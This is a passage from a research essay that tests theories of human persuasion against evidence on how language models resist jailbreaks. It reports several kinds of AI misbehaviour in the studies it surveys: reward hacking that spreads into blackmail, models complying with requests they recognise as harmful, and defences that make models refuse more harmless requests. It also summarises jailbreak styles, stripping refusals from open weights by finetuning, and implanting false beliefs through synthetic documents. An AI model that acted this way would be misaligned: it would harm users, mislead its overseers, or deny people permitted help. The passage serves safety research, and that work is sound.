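For Qwen, the average fell by less than one percentage point, but about 46 of the 159 requests went from breakable to unbroken. For R1-Distill, the average nearly doubled, but the share of requests that attackers could break hardly changed because it was already close to 100%. The gap between 61.6% and 91% shows that a few requests account for many of the successes. With 339 attempts per request, even rare false alarms by the automated judge would add to the count, so the true share for Qwen is probably somewhat lower than 61.6%.

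Fu and colleagues also used an attack in which one model revises its prompts in response to the target's answers. On average, this attack succeeded 12.8% of the time against Qwen3-8B trained by self-distillation and 8.6% of the time against the version trained on recorded answers. The self-distilled version had done better against fixed jailbreaks, so testing only with those would have led to the wrong conclusion about which version better resists an attacker who adapts.

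This also weakens the evidence for elaboration and embeddedness. Most of that evidence consists of average rates, and training on reasons or on a character could lower an average while leaving a few requests as likely to succeed as before. Those few requests matter more than the average when a model faces determined attackers. Experiments on attitudes can reasonably measure how far one message moves people on average, because few persuaders get hundreds of attempts at the same person.

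### Identical copies

An argument that persuades one voter may fail with another, who knows different things and cares about different people. But every conversation with a given version of a model runs on the same weights, so a prompt that works for one user will work equally well for everyone, apart from chance in sampling and differences in the product around the model.

The medical analogy behind inoculation fits models imperfectly. Vaccination also protects some people who were not vaccinated, because immune people slow the spread of a disease. One copy of a model can't protect another in this way, since anyone can use a working prompt on every copy once somebody publishes it. Embeddedness also gives a model less protection, because an attacker has to find only one weak point, while a persuader trying to overturn an opinion that many people hold for different reasons has to find one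 in each person.

Developers benefit from identical copies too. A developer who trains a model against a new attack can give every user the improved version at once, whereas nobody can inoculate a whole country that quickly. Adversarial training may therefore be more useful for models than inoculation is for people, even if it works differently.

### Access to the weights

A persuader can only influence a person from outside, but anyone who downloads an open model can change its weights. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 open models they wanted to use as attackers, because safety-trained models tend to refuse that job. A short round of further training removed the refusals and left the models' general abilities largely intact.

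This is the hardest case for the embeddedness view. A person's moral convictions are so connected to their other beliefs that nobody could remove them and leave the rest unchanged, whereas these models lost their refusals with little other change. The test isn't decisive, because as far as anyone outside the companies knows, the developers had not tried to tie the refusals to a whole character. A fair test would repeat the procedure on models with and without character training and compare how much further training each needs before it stops refusing, and how much else it loses.

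This difference matters much less for models that only their developers can alter, because those models face the same danger only if someone steals the weights.

### No established motive to defend a view

People argue back partly because they want to, perhaps to be right, to be consistent, or to avoid looking foolish. Three of the four views rely on such a motive. In elaboration and embeddedness, an attitude's connections give a person a reason to protect it, and in inoculation, a sense of threat makes the person prepare answers. A model without a motive like this could still benefit from the connections and prepared answers, but nothing would push it to use them.

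Some models' behaviour looks like motivated resistance. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet", and that the models seem to rebel as people do. The researchers had to make their prompts subtler to get an effect. They found that one model had written in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". But a model would do the same without wanting anything if it had learned from examples of people seeing through flattery, or if a developer had trained it to refuse manipulative requests. No experiment has yet separated these explanations, so we don't know whether the models have a motive to resist. This possible difference between models and people leaves a gap in the three views but doesn't refute them.

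### Changed output without changed belief

Persuasion aims to change an attitude, whereas Cialdini's principles concern compliance, or getting someone to do something. People often comply without changing their minds. Meincke and colleagues recorded whether models complied but did not record whether they judged the requests any differently.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model's activations contain one direction that tracks how harmful the model judges a request to be and another that tracks whether it will refuse. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the judgement of harm.

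*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these directions to compare successful jailbreaks on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Jailbreaks that assign the model a new character lowered the refusal signal but left the recognition of harm in place. Jailbreaks that reword the request lowered the recognition of harm, while the refusal signal stayed active. Requests disguised as code lowered both. Since the models complied with reworded requests despite an active refusal signal, that signal alone can't determine the answer.

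Only the role-playing attacks clearly change the model's output without changing its judgement. Rewording a request changes how the model classifies it, which is at least a change of something like belief, although a reader would sooner call it deception than persuasion. But recognition of harm returned while the models were writing the harmful answer, strongly after role-play and rewording and more weakly after code, and the models still continued the answer.

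Chua and colleagues tried to repair the missing link by training the two signals to rise together. For a harmful request, the training reduces

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations line up with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level that both should reach. Suppose m is 0.5. A role-playing jailbreak that leaves p_harm at 0.6 and p_ref at 0.1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. The researchers applied the same rule to activations during the answer, to catch attacks that the model recognises late. On average, attacks succeeded between four and five times less often afterwards. The models also trained on ordinary written refusals, however, so some of the gain may have come from those.

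This difference counts most against the elaboration view. Good reasons for judging a request harmful do little to stop an attack that leaves that judgment intact but blocks the refusal. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied failed in much the same way. But a direction in a network's activations is only a rough stand-in for a belief, and the measurements on two small models may not hold for larger ones.

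### Borrowing hypotheses without the mechanism

A defender of the comparison can accept all six differences and still find it useful. McGuire borrowed the idea of inoculation from medicine. The analogy was wrong about the mechanism, but it led to an experiment that nobody had thought to run, and the main result held up in a replication about sixty years later. Attitude research could similarly suggest new experiments on models.

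In Jordan's study, the simple prediction from human research failed on five of the nine models, but the research also suggested a useful comparison. The 1975 experiment had included controls to check whether the smaller request has to be a concession from the one just refused, and Jordan built a similar control for models. All nine complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing a request on another topic, though on two of them the difference could be due to chance. Someone thinking only about token probabilities might never have made that comparison. It showed that the concession increased compliance across the models, while the effect of having refused at all varied between them.

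There is also reason to expect some of the borrowed hypotheses to work. If models learned from text in which people give in to experts and keep their promises, their answers may follow those patterns without the feelings behind them. Attitude research might therefore suggest what to vary in training, such as how credible the sources in a training document appear.

The defence works better for some hypotheses than for others. A prediction about how one part of a conversation affects the next, such as that an early concession leads to later ones, depends only on text the model can see. Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompts support the prediction about concessions, even if the explanation is just that one helpful answer makes another more probable. A prediction that depends on remembering past attacks, or on wanting to win an argument, has much weaker support until someone shows that models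 have an equivalent of that memory or desire.

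## Whether fit with existing knowledge decides what holds

Most of the explanations so far depend on how a model learned a disposition: whether training gave reasons for it, made it part of a character, included attacks, or reached far enough into the model's answers. A disposition may also hold because it agrees with what the model already represents. If so, the same training would make some dispositions more durable than others.

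Whether fit with existing knowledge determines which dispositions hold is hard to test on refusals, because nobody has a good measure of how well a refusal agrees with everything else in a model. It is easier to test with facts, because researchers can use the same method to teach a model false claims that range from believable to absurd, then see which ones the model gives up.

### Belief depth

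In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with 24 false facts. They wanted to know whether a model believes an implanted claim or only repeats it, so they defined belief depth by three properties. Generality means the model uses the claim in related tasks that don't mention it. Robustness means the claim survives scrutiny and direct challenge. Internal representation concerns whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for things it learned in pretraining.

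They sorted the facts by how plausible a model would find them. "Cutoff" here means the date at which the model's training text ends.

| Class | Facts | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
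| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Another egregious claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, with supporting detail and consequences. They then tried three ways of implanting the claim in Llama 3.3 70B.

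In prompting, the researchers put the claim in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. In mechanistic editing, they used an algorithm called AlphaEdit to change the model components that seem to store a fact. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Kutasov and colleagues also used this third method to teach Claude its constitution.

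Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, though the test did not suit it. The method edits one short association at a time, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences to use it.

### Using a claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues tested generality by giving the model tasks in which the claim would matter indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Prompting and document training both did well, although egregious claims had less influence on practical tasks such as writing code.

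The LessWrong post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* objects to tests of this kind. Putting a false statement in a prompt presumably doesn't make a model believe it, so a test of belief that prompting can pass is flawed. This is a fair objection to relying on generality alone. Prompting and document training gave different results only when the researchers challenged the claims.

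They measured robustness in four settings:

- An open question about the claim, with no pressure, as a baseline.
- The same question after a system prompt saying that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- A request to find what was false in a passage that supported the claim.
- A debate over four turns, in which Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions and argued that the claim was false.

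Prompted models often stopped repeating the claims they had been given, while document-trained models mostly kept repeating theirs, except for some of the egregious ones. After the warning about false training, for example, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, but the document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because a prompted claim is only an instruction, and a later instruction to doubt it can cancel it, much as a request to drop a role cancelled the personas that Maiya and colleagues had set by system prompt. The debates were also weaker attacks than they sound. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude objected that a 52–48 margin was too narrow to justify such sweeping legal changes, but it never told the document-trained model that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.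 An opponent who argued from the facts might have done better.

Other experiments partly address this by confronting document-trained models with evidence against their implanted claims. When shown outside facts that contradicted a claim, the models usually found some vague way to reconcile the two. A detailed account of the truth, presented as a web search result, was much more effective and substantially reduced belief in the claim. But a false account presented the same way had a similar effect on the original model, which gave up things it had known. Implanted claims therefore resisted this kind of pressure about as poorly as real knowledge did.

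The gravity claim shows how a belief can hold in one setting and fail in another. The model used the false law,

F = Gm₁m₂/r³,

to solve physics problems. When asked to criticise a passage that stated this law, it correctly identified the law as false.

### Thinking for longer

Longer reasoning might expose conflicts between an implanted claim and a model's existing knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with six claims from three of the four classes, leaving out events after the cutoff. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought or for increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day, or forced it to use a set number of tokens. In every case, they also told it to look for contradictions.

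Extra thinking, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. In one example, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches usually went towards the truth when the false claim was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible, as one would expect if the model were drifting towards whatever best fitted its existing knowledge.

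Yong and Bach's models, by contrast, often reasoned their way out of a refusal after recognising that the request was harmful. This may be because a model has little incentive to change its answer to a factual question, whereas training has also rewarded it for helping, which makes a refusal harder to maintain.

### What the activations reveal

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. Prompted claims also passed this test, so it has the same weakness as the generality tests.

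In a stricter version, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on these and 20 facts they had not implanted, each time holding out one topic for testing. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all the false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Only the most plausible false claims had become indistinguishable from real knowledge.

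A probe may detect a claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes seem to have relied partly on this difference. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the further possibility that a model trained on such documents is playing a role or holds the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, document-trained models maintained subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than a model told to pretend did.

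### How far plausibility explains the result

Each side of the disagreement has some support, because the method and the claim both made a large difference. Document training held up where prompting collapsed on the same claim. When the method was the same, plausible falsehoods held up but some absurd ones did not.

Slocum and colleagues could predict the second difference before training. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. In most of their tests, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

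More training can partly make up for a lack of fit. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough for plausible claims, while egregious ones kept benefiting from more. Variety also mattered. Repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same total training, reduced agreement with an egregious claim about programmers who write "ignore below" in their code from 80% to 50%. The more plausible claims held up despite this change.

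The probability may not measure fit. Inverse-square gravity conflicts with the false law, but it also appears in an enormous amount of pretraining text, which the new documents have to outweigh. On the mechanical view, plausibility could just measure how much of the earlier training data contradicts a claim. The 24 facts were not chosen to separate these two explanations, which would require claims that contradict equally many sentences in the training data but differ in how much else would have to change if they were true.

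The results on document variety are better evidence that connections matter. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tests that required applying the claim elsewhere. This resembles embeddedness in people.

### Consistent documents and credible sources

People who aren't thinking hard often judge a message by its source, as some students did in the exam-policy experiment. One might expect a model to learn more from a document that cites a famous university than from one that cites no source.

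Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the model believed the claims equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason. Belief increased substantially when the documents agreed more closely with the invented world and stated its claims more directly.

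Labelling the documents as false reduced belief only in egregious claims, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were untrue.

This doesn't match either route to persuasion in the elaboration likelihood model. A careful reader of arguments might ignore the source's reputation, but would not believe a document that opened with a statement that it was false. The simplest explanation is that training raises the probability of the text, whoever is supposed to have written it.

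Credibility does matter inside a conversation. Users who presented contrary evidence with more confidence and authority changed the model's answers more, and invented web pages had the strongest effect. Meincke and colleagues likewise found that models comply more when a prompt cites an expert. Results about persuasion in a conversation therefore may not carry over to persuasion by training.

A lack of consistency may also explain why Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset worked so much worse without the final rewrite, which brought each answer closer to Claude's constitution. The unrewritten answers may have contained good enough reasons but been slightly inconsistent with one another, though nobody has tested this directly.

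One change to the training did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. It seems to have learned the claim as part of a role. If a developer teaches refusals only under special instructions, the model could likewise stop refusing without them.

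### False facts placed in the prompt

A later experiment complicates the contrast between prompting and training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its system prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen.

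The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. In a separate test of 80 facts, a user objected twice, first saying that reliable sources disagreed, then claiming to have checked them. The original model asserted the fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised this to 55%.

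So a model can hold on to a claim from its prompt under pressure. The original model treated the claim as something it had been told, and training taught it to treat that part of the prompt as a source of knowledge. This changes the explanation for why prompted claims didn't survive objections in the earlier experiments, but the main comparison still holds, because models trained on documents about one particular fact resisted objections better. The user's objections also contained no evidence, so they were a mild form of pressure.

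Egregious facts remained hard to implant. Events after the cutoff also held up poorly under pressure, although Slocum and colleagues had found them among the easiest to implant by training. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model knew nothing about such events and therefore attributed them to the prompt. If that is right, not contradicting what the model knows isn't enough for a claim to hold, and it helps if the model already knows something related.

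It is unclear how deep these beliefs were. The reinforcement learning optimized the main measure directly, so it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed. A method for translating activations into words indicated that the original model represented the false facts as false, while the trained models did not. But in the version without reinforcement learning, these translations did not predict which facts the model would maintain when the user objected. The approach worked less well in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on about 90% of the facts but left the prompt unmentioned at most 20% of the time.

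### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, and they list values among the things still untested. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) extended the testing to a belief about what is acceptable. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score) as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

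This worked by the usual measures, as the model approved of reward hacking more than the original did, including after hostile instructions, self-criticism and debate. The researchers then taught the model to cheat, using reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Models that learn to cheat this way often begin to misbehave more widely, for example by blackmailing people or framing a colleague. If the model really regarded cheating as harmless, learning to cheat should not have had this effect.

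The wider misbehaviour did appear in the model trained on the documents, and it was worse than without them. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, the four training runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Training on the documents had already made the model misbehave somewhat more in one of the tests, but leaving that test out did not change the conclusion. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable, did prevent the wider misbehaviour in the original model.

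Jose and Stastny attribute the failure to an association from pretraining, where text about cheating is often also about bad character. To check whether documents could influence later learning, they trained another copy of the model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not strongly associate these traits. After this copy learned to cheat, it more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. The documents could therefore add a new association, even though they had failed to override the one from pretraining.

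This supports the view that fit matters, but the implanted value did well in debate even though it conflicted with an existing association. The conflict appeared only in what the model learned next, so a developer who relied on the debate would have concluded that the value was deeply held. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task, and the two sets of documents differed in more than whether they opposed an existing association. A much larger set of documents might also have succeeded.

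Stating a goal as a fact may not give a model that goal either. Sutradhar and Roger tested their 27-billion-parameter model in a blackmail scenario, with and without a primary goal of putting results ahead of ethical concerns. The model used blackmail in 23 of 60 trials when the goal was an instruction, 14 of 60 when it was a fact in the slot, and 11 of 60 with no goal. The difference between 23 and 14 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that stating the goal as a fact made it more powerful.

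### What a refusal has to fit

A refusal can conflict with a model's other dispositions, above all the tendency to help, and with how people in the pretraining text tend to act in similar situations. But it isn't true or false, so it can't contradict the evidence as the gravity claim does. The closest equivalent to a claim's plausibility is probably how often the pretrained model would refuse a request before any safety training. Researchers could measure this for many kinds of request, train the model equally to refuse all of them, and check whether the refusals that were least likely at the start are the first to fail under attack.

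The results on facts apply most directly to the factual assumptions behind a refusal. A model may refuse because it believes a substance is dangerous or a user is unauthorised. An attacker can dispute that assumption without challenging the disposition itself, and Slocum and colleagues found that models readily give up even true beliefs when an authoritative-looking page contradicts them. If a refusal depends on one such assumption, the model may stop refusing once it gives up the assumption.

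Tests of belief depth measure what a model takes to be true. To test a refusal, they would also have to measure whether the model acts on its judgement that a request is harmful, since role-playing jailbreaks can succeed without changing that judgement.

The right response to a good argument also depends on whether it challenges a factual belief or a refusal. A model that still answers 450°F after reading a reliable cookbook that gives a different temperature is making a mistake, however robust its belief looks. But a persuasive argument for helping with a dangerous request may be a reason for more suspicion, since people with bad intentions have the most to gain from preparing one.

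## Whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks

Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so it matters a great deal how well a model's refusals hold up against attacks it wasn't trained on. The five views make different predictions about this.

If a refusal holds because the model learned the reasons for it, or because it belongs to a character, it should also hold against many unfamiliar attacks. The reasons for not helping a poisoner are the same whether the request arrives as a question, a film script or a piece of code, and an honest adviser would refuse all three. On the mechanical view, a refusal is protected only for the kinds of inputs and partial answers that training covered. Inoculation theory falls somewhere in between, because it predicts that refuting a few arguments also protects a belief against unrehearsed ones. The certainty view makes no clear prediction, because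 a model could be very sure of its refusals in one format and much less sure in another.

An attack can be unfamiliar in one respect and familiar in others. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks with three to five tines. The network may well get a six-tined fork wrong, even though the fork is like the training examples in material, shape and lighting. Similarly, a jailbreak can use new wording but provoke a kind of answer that the model has already learned to avoid.

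### Arguments nobody rehearsed

In another 1961 experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found that refuting some objections to a belief also protected it against objections that the defence had not refuted. McGuire had found no such protection from a refutational defence alone in a companion experiment, but later research mostly supports the claim that protection carries over to new objections. John Banas and Stephen Rains statistically combined 54 cases in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted attack better than untreated people by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which means the average inoculated person resisted better than about two thirds of untreated people. Banas and Rains found no reliable difference between attacks that used the refuted objections and attacks that used new ones.

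This is the best human evidence for broad transfer, but it leaves the cause unclear. Inoculation theory attributes the wider protection to threat, which should lead people to prepare defences even against objections they haven't heard. Yet Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when threat was greater. If threat isn't responsible, it is hard to know what a model would need to gain the same protection.

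"New" also has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in machine learning. A student reads a refutation of one argument against medical check-ups, then a different argument against check-ups. The equivalent for a model is a new excuse for the same dangerous request. Hiding the request in code or translating it into a rare language isn't an argument, so we can't tell from the human evidence whether protection would extend to these attacks.

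Protection also fades. Banas and Rains found that it was similar immediately and after a moderate delay, then declined after about two weeks. Inoculation theorists had expected it to grow for a while, as people worked on their defences, before declining. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues later studied *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players to recognise manipulation by having them spread fake news. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, probably because the tests served as practice. Without regular tests, it was no longer significant after two months.

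A developer can weaken a model's refusals by training it on another task, as Qi and colleagues did with dialogue summaries. Attackers also move on to methods that nobody used when the developer trained the model, so attack success rates can rise over time even if the model stays the same.

### Widening what training provokes

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations instead of its prompts, so developers don't have to collect jailbreaks for it. In most earlier versions, each disturbance has a single aim, such as making the model produce a fixed harmful reply or suppressing its tendency to refuse. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* argues that such aims are too narrow, because real jailbreaks also provoke role-play, code and answers in other languages.

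The method it proposes looks for many disturbances at once without specifying what the harmful answers should be. It adds each disturbance to the activations at an early layer and measures the resulting change at a later layer, averaged over several harmful requests. These average changes, c₁ to c_K, form the columns of a matrix C. The search then maximises the matrix's nuclear norm,

‖C‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

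where the singular values σ measure how far the columns extend in separate directions. Suppose two disturbances each cause a change of length 1. If both changes point the same way, the singular values are √2 and 0, for a total of 1.41. If the changes are at right angles, both values are 1 and the total is 2. The search therefore favours disturbances with strong effects that differ from one another. In one run with 64 disturbances, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% at the random starting point to 67% after nine updates, and those answers also became more varied in meaning.

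The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the disturbances, while answering harmless ones much as the original model did. The researchers tested three small models on seven kinds of jailbreak and compared their method with four earlier forms of latent adversarial training. The table gives scores out of 100 for how much the answers helped with the harmful requests. It includes only one earlier method, DAT, which had the lowest average score of the four on every model.

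| Model | Attacks | Original model | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of all seven | 29.4 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| | Disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Average of all seven | 15.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| | Disguised as code | 22.3 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Average of all seven | 50.8 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| | Disguised as code | 25.9 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

The earlier methods worked well against most of the attacks, including translation into other languages, but they lowered the score for requests disguised as code by only three to five points. The target-free method did much better on these requests, apparently because some of its disturbances had made the models write code-like harmful answers during training. If so, the models had already produced the behaviour that the disguise provoked, even though the disguise itself was new to them. This fits the mechanical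 view if coverage includes what a model does as well as what it reads.

The evidence that variety mattered more than the number of disturbances is weaker than it appears. The researchers compared the varied set of 64 disturbances, which matched the full 512 on Qwen, with training on one targeted disturbance at a time. Nobody trained a model on 64 similar disturbances. Going from one to 64 increased both number and variety, so either could explain the improvement.

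Some of the added resistance may also be general reluctance, since Llama refused 19.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 10.0%. The method is also limited because each disturbance adds a fixed pattern to the activations, while a real jailbreak may change them in ways that no fixed pattern can reproduce. After training, the most successful attack on Qwen and Mistral was one in which another model keeps rewriting the request. It scored 11.6 on Qwen and 11.2 on Mistral.

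### Training on trick questions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on material that had almost nothing to do with safety. In their opening example, a model asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away may recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, and overlook that the car has to be there. A jailbreak may work similarly, by using a harmless-looking story to distract a model from the request inside it. Wang and colleagues call the ability to notice such traps vigilance.

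They prepared 72,000 training examples from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for trick questions, and used self-distillation, the method that Fu and colleagues applied to refusals. Here the frozen copy that corrected the model's answers also received a note explaining the trap, but the model being trained did not. This is a little like inoculation because each example pairs a weak form of deception with a correction, though the deception is unrelated to the refusals that the training might protect.

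Wang and colleagues trained three open reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in this way. They also gave safety training to two versions of each model, one with the trick questions and one without. The safety data consisted of 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of answers to three sets of attacks that an automated judge labelled unsafe or controversial, averaged over the three models.

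| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 81 | 61 |
| Trick questions | 40 | 61 | 57 |
| Safety | 30 | 74 | 56 |
| Trick questions, then safety | 20 | 56 | 49 |

On WildJailbreak, training on trick questions alone helped all three models more than safety training alone did. Learning to refuse plain requests evidently did little against the test's disguised ones. Models with both kinds of training did better than those with safety training alone in all nine combinations of model and test.

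It is uncertain whether the tricks themselves were responsible. No comparison group was trained the same way on 72,000 ordinary questions, so correcting the models' own answers might have helped regardless of the subject. The data also included 681 safety-related questions, and the researchers trained each version of a model only once.

Most of the benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues combined the trick questions with a stronger safety method, SInternal, which teaches a model to check answers for safety and then applies reinforcement learning. Adding the trick questions lowered the average rate of unsafe or controversial answers from 17.4% to 15.1%. All of that improvement came from the DeepSeek model, whose average fell by about eight points, while the average for the two Qwen models rose slightly. Trick questions may mainly make up for weak safety training, and so add little to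 a model that has already been trained better.

Wang and colleagues examined models' written reasoning after ordinary safety training and found that models with and without training on trick questions recognised the real request behind a disguised one about equally often, although the researchers had expected vigilance to help with this. The models that had trained on trick questions were, however, 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. They were better at acting on what they had recognised, which the reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied had failed to do.

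The study also includes a mathematical account of when such training should transfer. In a simplified linear model, it derives a limit on D, the average change that a disguise makes to the model's representation of a request:

D ≤ ρ (k cos α + L sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the change in surface features such as wording and framing. The angle α measures how much that change differs from the variations in the trick questions. The number k is small if the model learned to ignore those variations, and L is its sensitivity to variations that training left out. If ρ is 1, k is 0.1 and L is 1, a disguise that varies only in familiar ways has an α of 0° and a limit of 0.1. At 60° the limit is 0.05 + 0.87 = 0.92, so training guarantees very little.

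So in this theory, vigilance still depends on what training covered. Training on trick questions can prepare a model for jailbreaks on different topics, but only if the two mislead in similar ways. Wang and colleagues did not measure α for any real jailbreak, so the theory can't yet predict which attacks will fail.

### Attacks designed around a defence

Claims that resistance transfers broadly usually rest on tests against a fixed set of attacks, many of them older than the defence. These attacks count as unfamiliar if the training data didn't include them, but they are only a sample of what an attacker could try, and nobody chose them to exploit the weaknesses that the new training left.

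An average success rate can be accurate for a test set but a very poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose a defence completely stops 98 of 100 styles of attack, but the other two each succeed 60% of the time. If a test uses every style equally often, the average success rate will be 1.2%. An attacker who discovers either of the two styles that work can use only that one and succeed 60% of the time.

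Fixed test sets also become less informative as developers use them. If a developer compares several settings and keeps the one that does best on a well-known collection of jailbreaks, they have partly fitted the defence to that collection, even if none of the prompts appeared in training.

Attacks designed around a particular defence have often defeated methods that looked nearly perfect against a fixed set of attacks. In Fu and colleagues' study, the ranking of two training methods on Qwen reversed once the attacker could respond to the model's answers. Han and colleagues' new method was an exception, and still stopped almost every attack from a model trained to break it. The main results for target-free training and trick questions come from standard attacks. They show that resistance extends to some unfamiliar attacks, but they are much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to find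 an attack that works.

### Broad transfer and poor generalization

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team studies what happens inside models and has recently investigated why Claude misbehaved in real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems.

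A study from August seems to point the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

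These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. The agents worked on failures that researchers had already identified and could measure. For privacy violations, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three public benchmarks. The incidents that Lindsey's team investigates tend to come from situations nobody thought to test, which are probably further from the training data than a new benchmark for a known failure. Chen and colleagues also report transfer for the strongest methods their agents found, so a developer who picks one method without such a search may well see less transfer.

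The same result can show both that resistance transfers and that it generalizes poorly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, trick questions followed by safety training lowered the rate of unsafe or controversial answers on WildJailbreak from 81% to 56%. The training had not included these attacks, so its effect transferred, but more than half the answers were still unsafe or controversial. Researchers who develop a method usually report the improvement, while a company deciding whether to release a model has to worry about the remaining failures.

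Transfer also depends on the kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice about ethical dilemmas carried over to honeypots, whereas training on near-copies of the honeypots did not improve results on separate audits. The mechanical view can easily explain the result for the near-copies, since they covered a narrow range of situations. But the advice looked nothing like the honeypots, so a defender of that view would have to find a less obvious similarity between them, as Wang and colleagues' theory tries to do for jailbreaks.

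Lindsey's remark about character is the biggest problem for the embeddedness view. Training a character is meant to produce behaviour that carries over to new situations, yet Anthropic, which has worked hard on Claude's character, often finds that the effects are narrow. A defender could reply that the training in those cases taught habits rather than character. That may be true, but it defends the view only if researchers can tell habits from character before the behaviour fails. Otherwise, saying that the character wasn't deep enough only restates that the behaviour didn't carry over.

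## Whether resistance reflects better judgement or blanket refusal

When training makes attacks on a model succeed less often, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Several of the defences described above also made models refuse harmless requests more often, so much of the evidence on resistance could reflect either change.

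### Separating judgement from caution

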